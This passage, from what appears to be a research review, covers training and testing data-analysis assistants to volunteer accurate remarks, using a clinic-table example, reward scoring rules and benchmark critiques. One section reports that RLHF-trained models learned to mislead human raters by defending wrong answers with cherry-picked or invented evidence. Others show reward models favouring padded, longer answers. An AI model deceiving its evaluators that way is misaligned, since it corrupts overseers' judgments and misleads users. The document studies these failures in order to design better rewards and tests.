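Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the clinic manager. Both correctly name January, but one wrongly adds that the reminders caused the April fall. Checking that claim takes effort, so 80 raters don't, and 60 of them prefer the fuller reply because it seems more insightful. The 20 who do check all prefer the shorter one. The fuller reply wins 60 to 40, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher.

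Training can turn this mild preference into a habit. If the penalty in step 3 has weight $\lambda$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the fuller reply over the shorter one by $e^{0.4/\lambda}$. Singhal and colleagues normally set $\lambda$ to 0.04, which would multiply the odds by more than 20,000. An assistant that used to add the explanation in one of every 100 replies would then add it in more than 99 of every 100. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

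### Longer and more convincing answers

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from preference training came from length alone. They trained small models on three sets of comparisons and measured how much the reward rose among answers of similar length. They also trained models without a reward model, scoring answers only on how close they came to a target length. AI judges then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before this training.

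| Questions | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins after normal training | Wins after length-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as rewarding what raters had preferred, though the AI judges may favour long answers too. Longer answers can also be more informative, so not all of the added length was padding.

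The bias toward long answers was hard to remove. The researchers tried several fixes, including penalizing length and leaving long answers out of training, but the answers were still longer than before preference training. When they balanced the general-question comparisons by length, the reward model stopped favouring long answers, but it then predicted raters' choices only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

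Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a more serious problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is preference training with human raters. Their model read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it. People had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. After the model's preference training, people approved its answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of its wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

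The trained model learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and subtle errors about cause and effect, although nobody had told it to mislead anyone. More careful raters may not be enough to prevent this, because one of the two reward models was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit.

Both studies used models that are now very old, but later work has found similar weaknesses in how raters judge help. In a coding example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge rated a complete-looking but wrong program as more helpful than a reply that asked what the user needed. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4o whether users would accept offers of unrequested help. GPT-4o approved every offer in the cases where human raters said the user needed no help.

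People often like volunteered help. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) had a model answer users who had just finished a task, with and without instructions to add something useful based on a detail the user had mentioned. In one case, the model suggested loading the car in reverse order, so that the items needed first come out first. Excluding ties, human raters preferred the replies written with the instructions in 80% of 144 comparisons. But anyone can judge a tip about packing a car by common sense. A reward model trained on choices like these might also learn to favour claims about reminders, which raters can't judge that way.

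### A score that discourages guessing

If an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, students should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are in the same position. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and scoring as follows. A right claim earns 1, silence earns 0, and a wrong claim loses $t/(1-t)$. A claim with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

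$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. It is the earlier threshold for speaking in different units. For the explanation about the reminders, $t$ is 2/3, so the penalty is 2. An assistant that gives the explanation a probability of 0.5 would expect to lose half a point by stating it. At 0.8, it would expect to gain 0.4. (The paper pairs a penalty of 2 with a threshold of 0.75, but by its own formula that threshold needs a penalty of 3.)

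Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for tests and want each test's instructions to state its threshold. The same scores could serve as a training reward if someone can determine which claims are right. For the reminders, the developer would have to train on data whose true causes they know, for instance because they generated it.

If the reward adds up points for each claim, an assistant that chooses how many claims to make can raise its score by adding trivial ones. It could earn a point for saying that February had fewer missed appointments than January, and another for saying the same of March. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a model trained to write research reports, instead bases part of the reward on an average. An AI judge labels each sentence as material (removing it would change the advice), supporting or non-essential, and the weights of these labels are averaged. Each non-essential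 sentence therefore lowers the score, even if it is true.

### Missed warnings need their own penalty

With a penalty of 2 for every wrong claim, the assistant would learn to say too little about the repeated week. If it thinks the second copy has a 50% chance of being a mistake, a warning has an expected score of −0.5, so saying nothing scores better. But the manager would want the warning at any probability above about 5%.

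A smaller penalty for false alarms would make a warning about repeated rows worth giving, but silence would still score 0. An assistant that never checks for them would miss only a point that it could earn more easily elsewhere. Grading the requested answer helps only if the grader has noticed the repeated rows, because "March, with 214" looks right in the uncorrected table. It also doesn't help when the repeated week is in August and can't change the answer.

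The remedy is to subtract points for staying silent about a real fault. If a false alarm costs $k$ and a missed fault costs $m$, a warning scores better than silence when

$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k + m}$$

| Remark | Right | Wrong | Silence when the remark would be right | Speak above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder explanation | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Data warning, same scores | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.67 |
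| Data warning, own scores | 1 | −0.5 | −9 | 0.05 |

A developer can create the training examples by duplicating a week's rows in a clean table, so that the correct warning is known. The warning should get the point only if it identifies the repeated rows. If a vague warning also got the point, and one table in ten had a fault, an assistant that added "some rows may be repeated" to every reply would average −0.35 per table, while one that never warned would average −0.9. Training would then favour the stock warning over silence, and managers would soon stop reading it.

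Evidence from other tasks suggests that such penalties work, but that reducing one kind of error can increase another. *When2Speak* (2026) trained models to decide when to join a group conversation. Models trained only on examples missed 52% of the moments when they should have spoken. Further training, with a reward that weighed the different errors, cut this to 19–22% but raised false interruptions from 4% to 20–23%.

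*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), on customer support, describes the same problem with rewarding accuracy alone: an agent can avoid errors by giving short replies or passing the customer to a person. Its solution is to also measure how much of a human operator's reply the agent covers, counting only what the agent could have known from its own data. That restriction matters at the clinic too. If an experienced analyst wrote that bookings had moved to site B, but the assistant's table had no site column, rewarding the assistant for matching the analyst would teach it to make things up.

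### Training initiative directly

Lu and colleagues trained models to offer help before anyone asks. They recorded people's computer activity and used it to generate 6,790 training events in coding, writing and daily life. For a separate set of events, three people judged whether a user would accept each offer. Silence counted as correct only if the user needed no help, so the labels covered both missed and unwanted help. A reward model trained on these judgments agreed with people in 92% of test cases.

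The trained models still offered help too often. Training one of them, Qwen2-7B, reduced the share of its offers that were unwanted from 56% to 50%. When the researchers let GPT-4o revise its offers after feedback from the reward model, the share fell from 52% to 45%, but GPT-4o also became much more likely to say nothing when the user needed help. Acceptance is also the wrong training target for explanations, because a manager may gladly accept a false one.

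Wu, Galley and colleagues instead reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. During training, another model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward rises with how well the task turns out and how engaging an AI judge finds the conversation, and falls with the amount of text. A question that would earn no reward by itself can therefore score well if it leads to a better document or program.

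In a trial where 201 people wrote documents with an AI's help, users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and took 10.4% less time. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also became less likely to answer clear questions directly (72%, down from 90%), and "Which month had the most?" is a clear question.

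At the clinic, this method would work only if the simulated conversation revealed the mistake. A simulated manager who believes the explanation will thank the assistant and order more reminders, and the conversation will end before anyone discovers that the reminders don't help. So the developer would have to score the manager's final decision against the true cause.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on software and web research tasks and scored its questions as well as its work. The agent earned a reward for completing the task and a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions were easy for the user to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that required the user to do extra work. The trained agent asked a question in 85% to 100% of tasks with vague instructions, up from about half, and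 still asked few when the instructions were precise. When its questions weren't scored, the agent asked more and more of the burdensome ones.

In a trial with 33 programmers, participants said the agent asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, but some criticized it for excessive or generic questions. Its simulated users had probably made questions seem easier to answer than they were for real users.

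Some questions don't need to go to the user. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose which question to look up next. At a given step, they try eight questions, let the search continue after each, and train the model to prefer the ones that lead to more of the evidence the task needs. No rater or reward model has to judge the questions. On one set of questions that required several lookups in sequence, the trained model found 90% of the needed evidence, up from 78% without this training.

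An assistant trained this way on tables might check each site's missed rate and then its bookings to learn why the overall rate fell in April before saying anything to the manager. But Levy and colleagues report that the model learned what to ask more readily than when to stop. They also found that the extra evidence did not yet clearly improve its final answers. Human preferences would be a poor substitute for their method, because two raters agreed on the better question in only 68% of pairs, and chance would give about 50%.

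### Methods tested on data analysis

Two recent projects train agents to analyse data. *Towards Autonomous Business Intelligence via Data-to-Insight Discovery Agent* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called AIDA, trained on data from Alibaba's instant-delivery business. AIDA gains 1 point for a valid new insight and loses 2 for an invalid one, the same scores as for the reminders, so reporting a new insight raises its expected score only when the insight is more than two-thirds likely to count as valid. It also gains 0.7 for refuting one of its earlier insights, which encourages it to look for its own mistakes.

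It is hard to decide which insights are valid. AIDA's training uses an AI judge for this, based partly on whether the insight identifies the most important factors. A separate check penalizes numbers that don't appear in the data. "The reminders cut the missed rate from 18% to 14%" would pass that check even if the reminders didn't cause the drop, because both numbers are real. The researchers found that heavy penalties for invented numbers could make the agent's reasoning suddenly shrink and training collapse, so they added a small reward for sufficiently long reasoning. AIDA did better than agents that follow a fixed workflow.

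*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for showing where its claims come from. The agent links each number to the computation that produced it and each conclusion to the claims it rests on. Training rewards correct answers, code that runs, and conclusions that follow from their premises. The agent could trace 88% of the claims in its answers to evidence, compared with 79% for the next best system. It also narrowly had the highest overall score on four data-analysis benchmarks.

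For the April fall, such an agent would have to record that it inferred the effect of the reminders from two facts, the lower rate and the date the reminders started. A judge could easily see that these facts aren't enough to support the inference. But the links only show where a claim came from and don't guarantee that it is true.

| Method | What training favours | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Offers that users would accept, and silence when they need no help | Coding, writing, daily life |
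| Wu, Galley and colleagues | Replies that improve the later conversation | Documents, code, mathematics |
| Sun and colleagues | Completed tasks, easy questions, users' stated preferences | Software, web research |
| Levy and colleagues | Questions that lead to needed evidence | Multi-step questions, customer service |
| Wu, Li and colleagues | Valid and important insights | Business data |
| Jin and colleagues | Correct answers with traceable claims | Data analysis |

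Neither data-analysis project trains an agent to decide whether to volunteer something. AIDA's users ask for insights, so every insight is part of the requested answer, and Jin and colleagues' agent answers the question it receives. The methods that train agents to take initiative come from tasks where it is easier to tell what would help. Zhao and colleagues point out in their chart assistant paper that most agents that take initiative serve users who have narrow goals and follow steps in a fixed order. People exploring data often don't know what they are looking for.

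### Training from written principles

A developer can also replace many of the human comparisons with written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. An AI judge then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on its choices. OpenAI likewise trains its models to follow its Model Spec.

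For data analysis, the principles could include "Point out any fault that could change the answer" and "Don't name a cause until you have looked for others". A judge can often tell from the reply alone whether it presents a guess as a fact, even without knowing what caused the April fall. But an assistant could learn to write "I compared both sites" without having compared them, so the judge should also see the assistant's computations.

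An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports training on written instructions, at least for software and web research. They wrote 20 user preferences, such as wanting no questions or wanting them only at the start, and trained the agent on 12 of them. They used simple rules to check whether the agent followed six of the 20, and an AI judge with written criteria for the rest. On the software tasks, the agent's score for following preferences rose from 69 to 89 out of 100, and it also improved on the eight preferences it had not trained on. When the researchers rewarded only completed tasks, the score fell to 57. A developer who trains an analyst only to get the right month may also make it worse at following instructions like "just answer the question".

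### Prompts and user settings

Changing the prompt is much easier than training. The trial of *ProactBench*'s instructions is encouraging, because adding them to the prompt was enough to make the model write replies that people preferred. But prompts are better at getting a model to say more than at making it choose well. When Wu, Galley and colleagues told an untrained model to ask follow-up questions, it produced better documents but sometimes asked when nothing was unclear. People using it took about 6% longer than people using the same model without the prompt. Lu and colleagues told models to offer only essential help, and most still offered too much.

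A prompt can also state the confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this with Google's Gemma 27B. Without a stated threshold, the model tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%. It responded to stated thresholds, but weighted its own confidence only about two-thirds as much as it should have. Telling an assistant "suggest a cause only if you are at least 67% sure" would therefore probably change its behaviour, but not set the threshold at exactly 67%.

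Fu and colleagues train the model that writes the help separately from the step that decides whether to offer it, so a developer can change the threshold for offering help without retraining that model. They tested this on the tasks Lu and colleagues collected. A data assistant could use the same design with a separate threshold for each kind of remark, so that a manager who wants no explanations could switch them off and still be told about the repeated week.

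## How to test whether an assistant volunteers the right amount

After changing an assistant's prompt or training, a developer needs to know whether it now makes better remarks or just more of them. Real uploads are poorly suited to testing this because often nobody knows which rows are duplicates or why a rate fell. The test proposed here uses generated tables, so the person who builds it knows the correct answers. It combines existing methods, but nobody seems to have run the complete test.

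### Four kinds of case

The builder writes a program that generates a year of appointments for an imaginary clinic and uses it to produce four kinds of case.

The first kind has no real effects. Every appointment has the same 15% chance of being missed, whatever the month, site or doctor, so any difference the assistant presents as meaningful is a false discovery. The builder shouldn't use a real table that merely seems to have no effects, because even a weak effect can change an assistant's answers. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), agents answered research questions on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Their answers were further towards yes when the explanatory variable accounted for just 1% of the variation in the outcome than when it accounted for none.

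In the second kind of table, the builder plants an effect. For example, bookings move from site A to site B in April, the month the reminders begin, and the reminders do nothing. Only half of these tables should have a site column, so that the assistant can find the true explanation in some and can only guess at it in the others. The reminders should work in a few tables, because otherwise an assistant could do well by always denying that they do.

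A planted effect can get lost among the other patterns in a table. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) handles this with a separate program that measures each finished table and rejects it if the effect is too faint or another column could equally well be the answer.

The third kind has a fault that changes the requested answer, such as the repeated week that puts March ahead of January. The builder keeps a clean copy of each table and confirms that the clean and faulty copies give different answers. *RADAR* builds its tables this way and alters at most 10% of the rows. However, its prompt includes an instruction to watch for all five of its fault types. This test should leave out any such hint, because the clinic manager doesn't give one. The builder also has to add repeated rows, which are not among *RADAR*'s five types.

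The fourth kind of test pairs a narrow request, such as "Which month had the most missed appointments?", with an open one about the same table, such as "What should I know about this table?" Both should be worded as a manager would ask them, because wording can affect accuracy. Jia and colleagues tested models on questions about how one column affects another. The models were right 51% of the time when the questions used statistical terms and 33% of the time when they used business language.

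### Splitting a reply into claims

Suppose the assistant gives this reply to the narrow request, about a table in which the reminders did nothing:

> January had the most missed appointments, with 190, once I took out the repeated week in March. The missed rate fell from 18% to 14% in April because text reminders began. I'd send more of them.

A grader splits it into claims and checks each one against the program that generated the table.

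| Claim | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| January had the most, with 190 | Requested answer | Right |
| A week in March appears twice | Requested answer, as a necessary warning | Right |
| The rate fell from 18% to 14% | Volunteered pattern | Right |
| The reminders caused the fall | Volunteered explanation | Wrong |
| The clinic should send more reminders | Volunteered recommendation | Wrong |

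One of the three volunteered claims is right. If the grader had also listed "text reminders began in April", the score would have been two out of four, so the builder needs to set the rules for splitting replies into claims before seeing any replies. The builder should report the number of volunteered claims beside the share that are right, because an assistant can raise that share by adding trivial truths.

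The grader needs special rules for chance differences and lucky guesses. In a table with no real effects, "patients missed 19% of Dr Okafor's appointments and 15% of everyone else's" may be correct arithmetic, but a manager will take it as a fact about Dr Okafor. The grader should count it as right only if the reply says that the difference could be due to chance. If the table has no site column and the assistant states that bookings moved to site B, the grader should count the claim as wrong even when it is true in the simulation, because nothing in the data supports it.

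Splitting text into claims is an established method. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check biographies written by language models, breaks a text into short facts and reports the share that a reference source supports. It doesn't measure what the text left out. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) scores omissions too. In its example, an agent planning a model to predict failed payments lost marks partly because it didn't exclude a column recording when a payment last failed, which could give away the outcome. This is similar to an assistant failing to warn a user about a problem in the data.

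It also helps to record how a claim is wrong. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover published findings and sorts their wrong claims into those that contradict the finding, don't address the question, go beyond the evidence, or offer a plausible alternative that the original results don't support. Depending on the agent, between 76% and 95% of the wrong claims contradicted the finding or didn't address the question.

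### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Volunteered claims that are right | Right volunteered claims divided by all volunteered claims, for each kind of remark |
| Necessary warnings given | Faulty tables with a correct warning divided by all faulty tables |
| False alarm rate | Clean tables with a false warning divided by all clean tables |
| Calibration | Share of claims that are right at each level of stated confidence |
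| Change in volume | Claims beyond the worst month under the open request, minus those under the narrow one |

As in training, a warning should count as correct only if it identifies the planted fault.

To test calibration, the builder can group claims by wording and check how often each group is right. Suppose the assistant states 60 claims without any doubt, of which 45 are right, and begins another 40 with "I'm not sure", of which 20 are right. The wording helps the manager judge which claims to trust, since 75% of the first group are right and only 50% of the second. But the assistant is still overconfident, because a quarter of the claims it states without doubt are wrong.

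The assistant should offer many more patterns, explanations and recommendations when the request is open than when it is narrow, but about the same number of necessary warnings. If it adds five remarks to both replies, it is ignoring the request. If it warns about the repeated week only when the request is open, it has taken the narrow request too literally.

An open request can also make the assistant's remarks worse. When *InsightBench* replaced its specific goals with "I want to find interesting trends in this dataset", the score of its own agent, running on GPT-4o, fell from 0.60 to 0.40. The builder should therefore compare both the number of claims and the share that are correct under specific and open requests.

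### Why most warnings can be false

If an assistant correctly flags 42 of 50 planted faults (84%) and raises false alarms on 9 of 50 clean tables (18%), then 42 of its 51 warnings (82%) are right. But half of the test tables have faults, and the share of real uploads with faults is probably much lower.

If 5% of real tables have faults, then 50 out of 1,000 are faulty and 950 are clean. The assistant flags 42 of the faulty ones and 171 of the clean ones, so only 42 of its 213 warnings are right, or about 20%. In general, if $s$ is the share of faults it flags, $f$ the false alarm rate and $b$ the share of tables with faults, the share of warnings that are right is

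$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

| Tables with faults | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 82% |

A warning that is right 20% of the time can still be worth giving. With the earlier illustrative values, any accuracy above about 5% is enough. But those values don't account for the possibility that a manager who gets four false alarms for every real fault will stop reading the warnings.

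If faults are more common in the test set than in real uploads, an assistant that says "I'm 80% sure there's a fault" with every warning can look well calibrated in the test but be badly overconfident in use. The builder should estimate how common faults are in real uploads and weight the test results to match.

When 5% of tables have faults, half of the assistant's warnings will be right if its false alarm rate is about 4.4%, or roughly 2 in 50 clean tables. Testing only 50 clean tables can't establish a rate that low, because even if the assistant raised no false alarms, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 clean tables without a false alarm. Clean tables take almost no effort to generate, so the test should include far more of them than faulty ones.

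### What existing tests reward

*InsightBench* rewards an agent for finding planted insights and doesn't penalize false ones. Let $G$ be the set of planted insights, $A$ the agent's insights, and $M(g,a)$ a grader's score for how well $a$ matches $g$. The score for a table is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{a \in A} M(g,a)$$

*InsightBench* counts only the best match for each planted insight, so an extra claim can raise the score but never lower it. If an assistant confidently named 15 causes for the April fall and one was correct, it would get full marks for that insight. *InsightBench*'s agent generates 15 insights for each table, but the tables have fewer than five planted insights on average.

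The benchmark includes a small check for false positives. One dataset has several versions, in which the time taken to resolve incidents rises at different rates or falls. No model reported a rise when there was none. But the check covered only that rise, so it would have missed any other invented trend.

Researchers still use this kind of scoring. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its GPT-5 agent scored 61.9% on *InsightBench*, compared with 47.1% for the benchmark's own agent on the same model. In *CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026), agents running on cheaper models found 49% to 55% of the planted insights. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses the same best-match method. None of these scores measures how many false insights a manager would have had to read.

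Zhu and colleagues' *InsightEval* adds a measure of precision, which scores each of the agent's insights by how well it matches the closest listed one. The best agent, running on the now outdated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.63 on precision and 0.55 on finding the listed insights. False claims lower the precision score, but so do true claims that aren't on the list. To credit those, *InsightEval* had three language models judge each unlisted insight and accepted it if two agreed. The judges received the goal, a description of the table's columns and earlier insights, so they could judge whether a claim was plausible but often not whether it was true.

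An incomplete or faulty answer key can badly distort the results. *MExAS* (2026), which tests agents on finding every relevant document in a collection, examined 1,000 supposed false positives and judged 58.5% of them to be errors in the original labels. If the same share held for a data assistant with a measured precision of 80%, its true precision would be about 92%. Liu and colleagues examined 20 planted insights from *InsightBench* that their agent had matched poorly and attributed 45% of the failures to annotation errors, such as a reference to printers that didn't appear in the data. Generated tables reduce this problem because the builder can check an unexpected claim against the program that produced them.

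*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) does penalize bad choices in the analysis, but it doesn't score how agents interpret their results, so an agent could choose a sound model and then credit the reminders anyway. Experts analysed 12 datasets and agreed on which choices of variables, data preparation and statistical models were justifiable. An agent's score combines how often its choices match the experts' with how many of the experts' choices it covers in ten runs. The highest score in the original paper was 44.8 out of 100, for an agent using GPT-4o. More recent papers that use the datasets, such as *Agentic-imodels* (2026) and *CauProphet* (2026), score agents differently, so their results aren't comparable.

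Other tests do check the answer but draw attention to the problem. A typical question in *SleuthBench* states that some rows have unusual values and asks which ones, so the model doesn't have to decide whether anything is wrong. Six models from 2026 answered 83.8% of its data-quality questions correctly, and 41.9% of those about how columns affect an outcome. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 87% and 72%. The models would probably catch fewer faults if nobody asked about them. To test restraint, one type of question adds a very rare group to the table and asks whether there is enough evidence to say anything about it.

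*RADAR* is closer to the clinic example because its questions don't mention the fault. Using code, the older model o4-mini correctly answered every question about clean tables and 41% to 83% of those about faulty ones, depending on the type of fault. However, *RADAR* grades only the final answer, so an assistant would get full marks even if it removed the repeated week without telling the manager that the file needs fixing.

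Tests of proactive behavior, such as *ProactBench* and the work by Lu and colleagues, mostly measure whether people accept or prefer the help, not whether it is accurate.

### Can an AI grade the replies?

A test with hundreds of tables produces thousands of claims, so most builders will want an AI to grade them. Some AI graders are very poor. *InsightBench* originally used Llama 3 and found that it ranked agents much as GPT-4o did. But when Liu and colleagues used Llama 3, it nearly always gave 7 out of 10, a score copied from its instructions, even for insights that clearly didn't match. The two graders they switched to both scored the same agent highest, but one gave it 61.9% and the other 69.3%.

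AI graders are more accurate on narrow tasks. *BLADE* uses GPT-4o to translate an agent's code into a standard form and to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Two of its authors reviewed 615 of these outputs and found 92% to 97% correct, depending on the task. For the clinic test, the AI could split a reply into claims and label them, and ordinary code could then check the numbers, such as a claim that the rate fell to 14%.

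Even a good grader can distort the measured rate of a rare event. If it mistakes 4% of harmless replies for warnings, it adds about two false alarms per 50 clean tables, nearly the whole 4.4% allowance. People should therefore check every false alarm the grader reports and a random sample of the replies it passed. The builder can also add replies with known errors to test whether the grader catches them.

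### A trial with people

Generated tables can show that an explanation is wrong, but not whether a manager would believe it. Asking people to rate the replies won't show that either. In *Insights Generator* (2026), 12 experts rated 23 findings from two systems that diagnose problems in AI agents. The experts barely agreed with one another, and the two systems' average ratings were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. Yet when practitioners used the systems' reports to improve an agent, without knowing which system had produced them, the agent's performance rose by 30 percentage points with one system's reports and 16 with the other's.

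A trial for data assistants should likewise measure what people do. Each participant plays the clinic manager, receives several tables and asks for the worst month. Everyone gets the same correct answer, including any necessary warning. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of three versions:

- Answer only: the assistant adds nothing.
- Offer: it asks "Would you like me to look at what changed in April?" and gives its explanation only if the person accepts.
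- Full interpretation: it adds the pattern, an explanation and a recommendation.

The explanation should be wrong as often as the assistant's explanations were on the generated tables. Many experiments on automation bias made advice wrong much more often than that, which makes it hard to judge the overall effect in practice.

After each table, participants mark statements such as "The reminders reduced missed appointments" as true, false or impossible to tell. The researchers should count true and false beliefs separately, because full interpretation may well increase both. Participants then divide a fixed budget between reminders, extra staff and savings, and earn a bonus based on what happens in the simulated clinic. The researchers also record how long each decision takes.

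Checking is harder to measure, but the software can record whether someone sorts the rows or compares the two sites. Zhao and colleagues collected 9,216 interactions from just ten people and matched them with what those people said aloud, which helped explain their pauses. A week after the first test, participants could receive another table with a repeated week of data, this time with no warning. If people who received full interpretation in the first test miss the repeat more often than the others, the assistant has made them less careful.

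The researchers need to keep everyone in their assigned group when comparing results. People who accept the offer are probably more curious or more careful than those who decline, so comparing only acceptors with the answer-only group would mix up the effect of the offer with those differences. Including the decliners also shows whether the offer itself suggests an idea. A fourth group could receive an offer that names the reminders.

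Such a trial has to be fairly large. It needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of people who hold a false belief. Comparing three groups with one another takes three tests, and a Bonferroni correction for those tests raises the number to about 390 in each group, or nearly 1,200 in all.

No published trial seems to have compared these three versions. Khan and colleagues didn't randomly assign anyone to an answer-only version, but they found that some people, once they saw what the assistant was using to follow them, changed how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that it could read them better. Similarly, participants in a larger trial who know that it is recording whether they check the data may check it more than they would at work. The researchers should therefore ask for consent to record everything and explain only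 afterwards which actions mattered.
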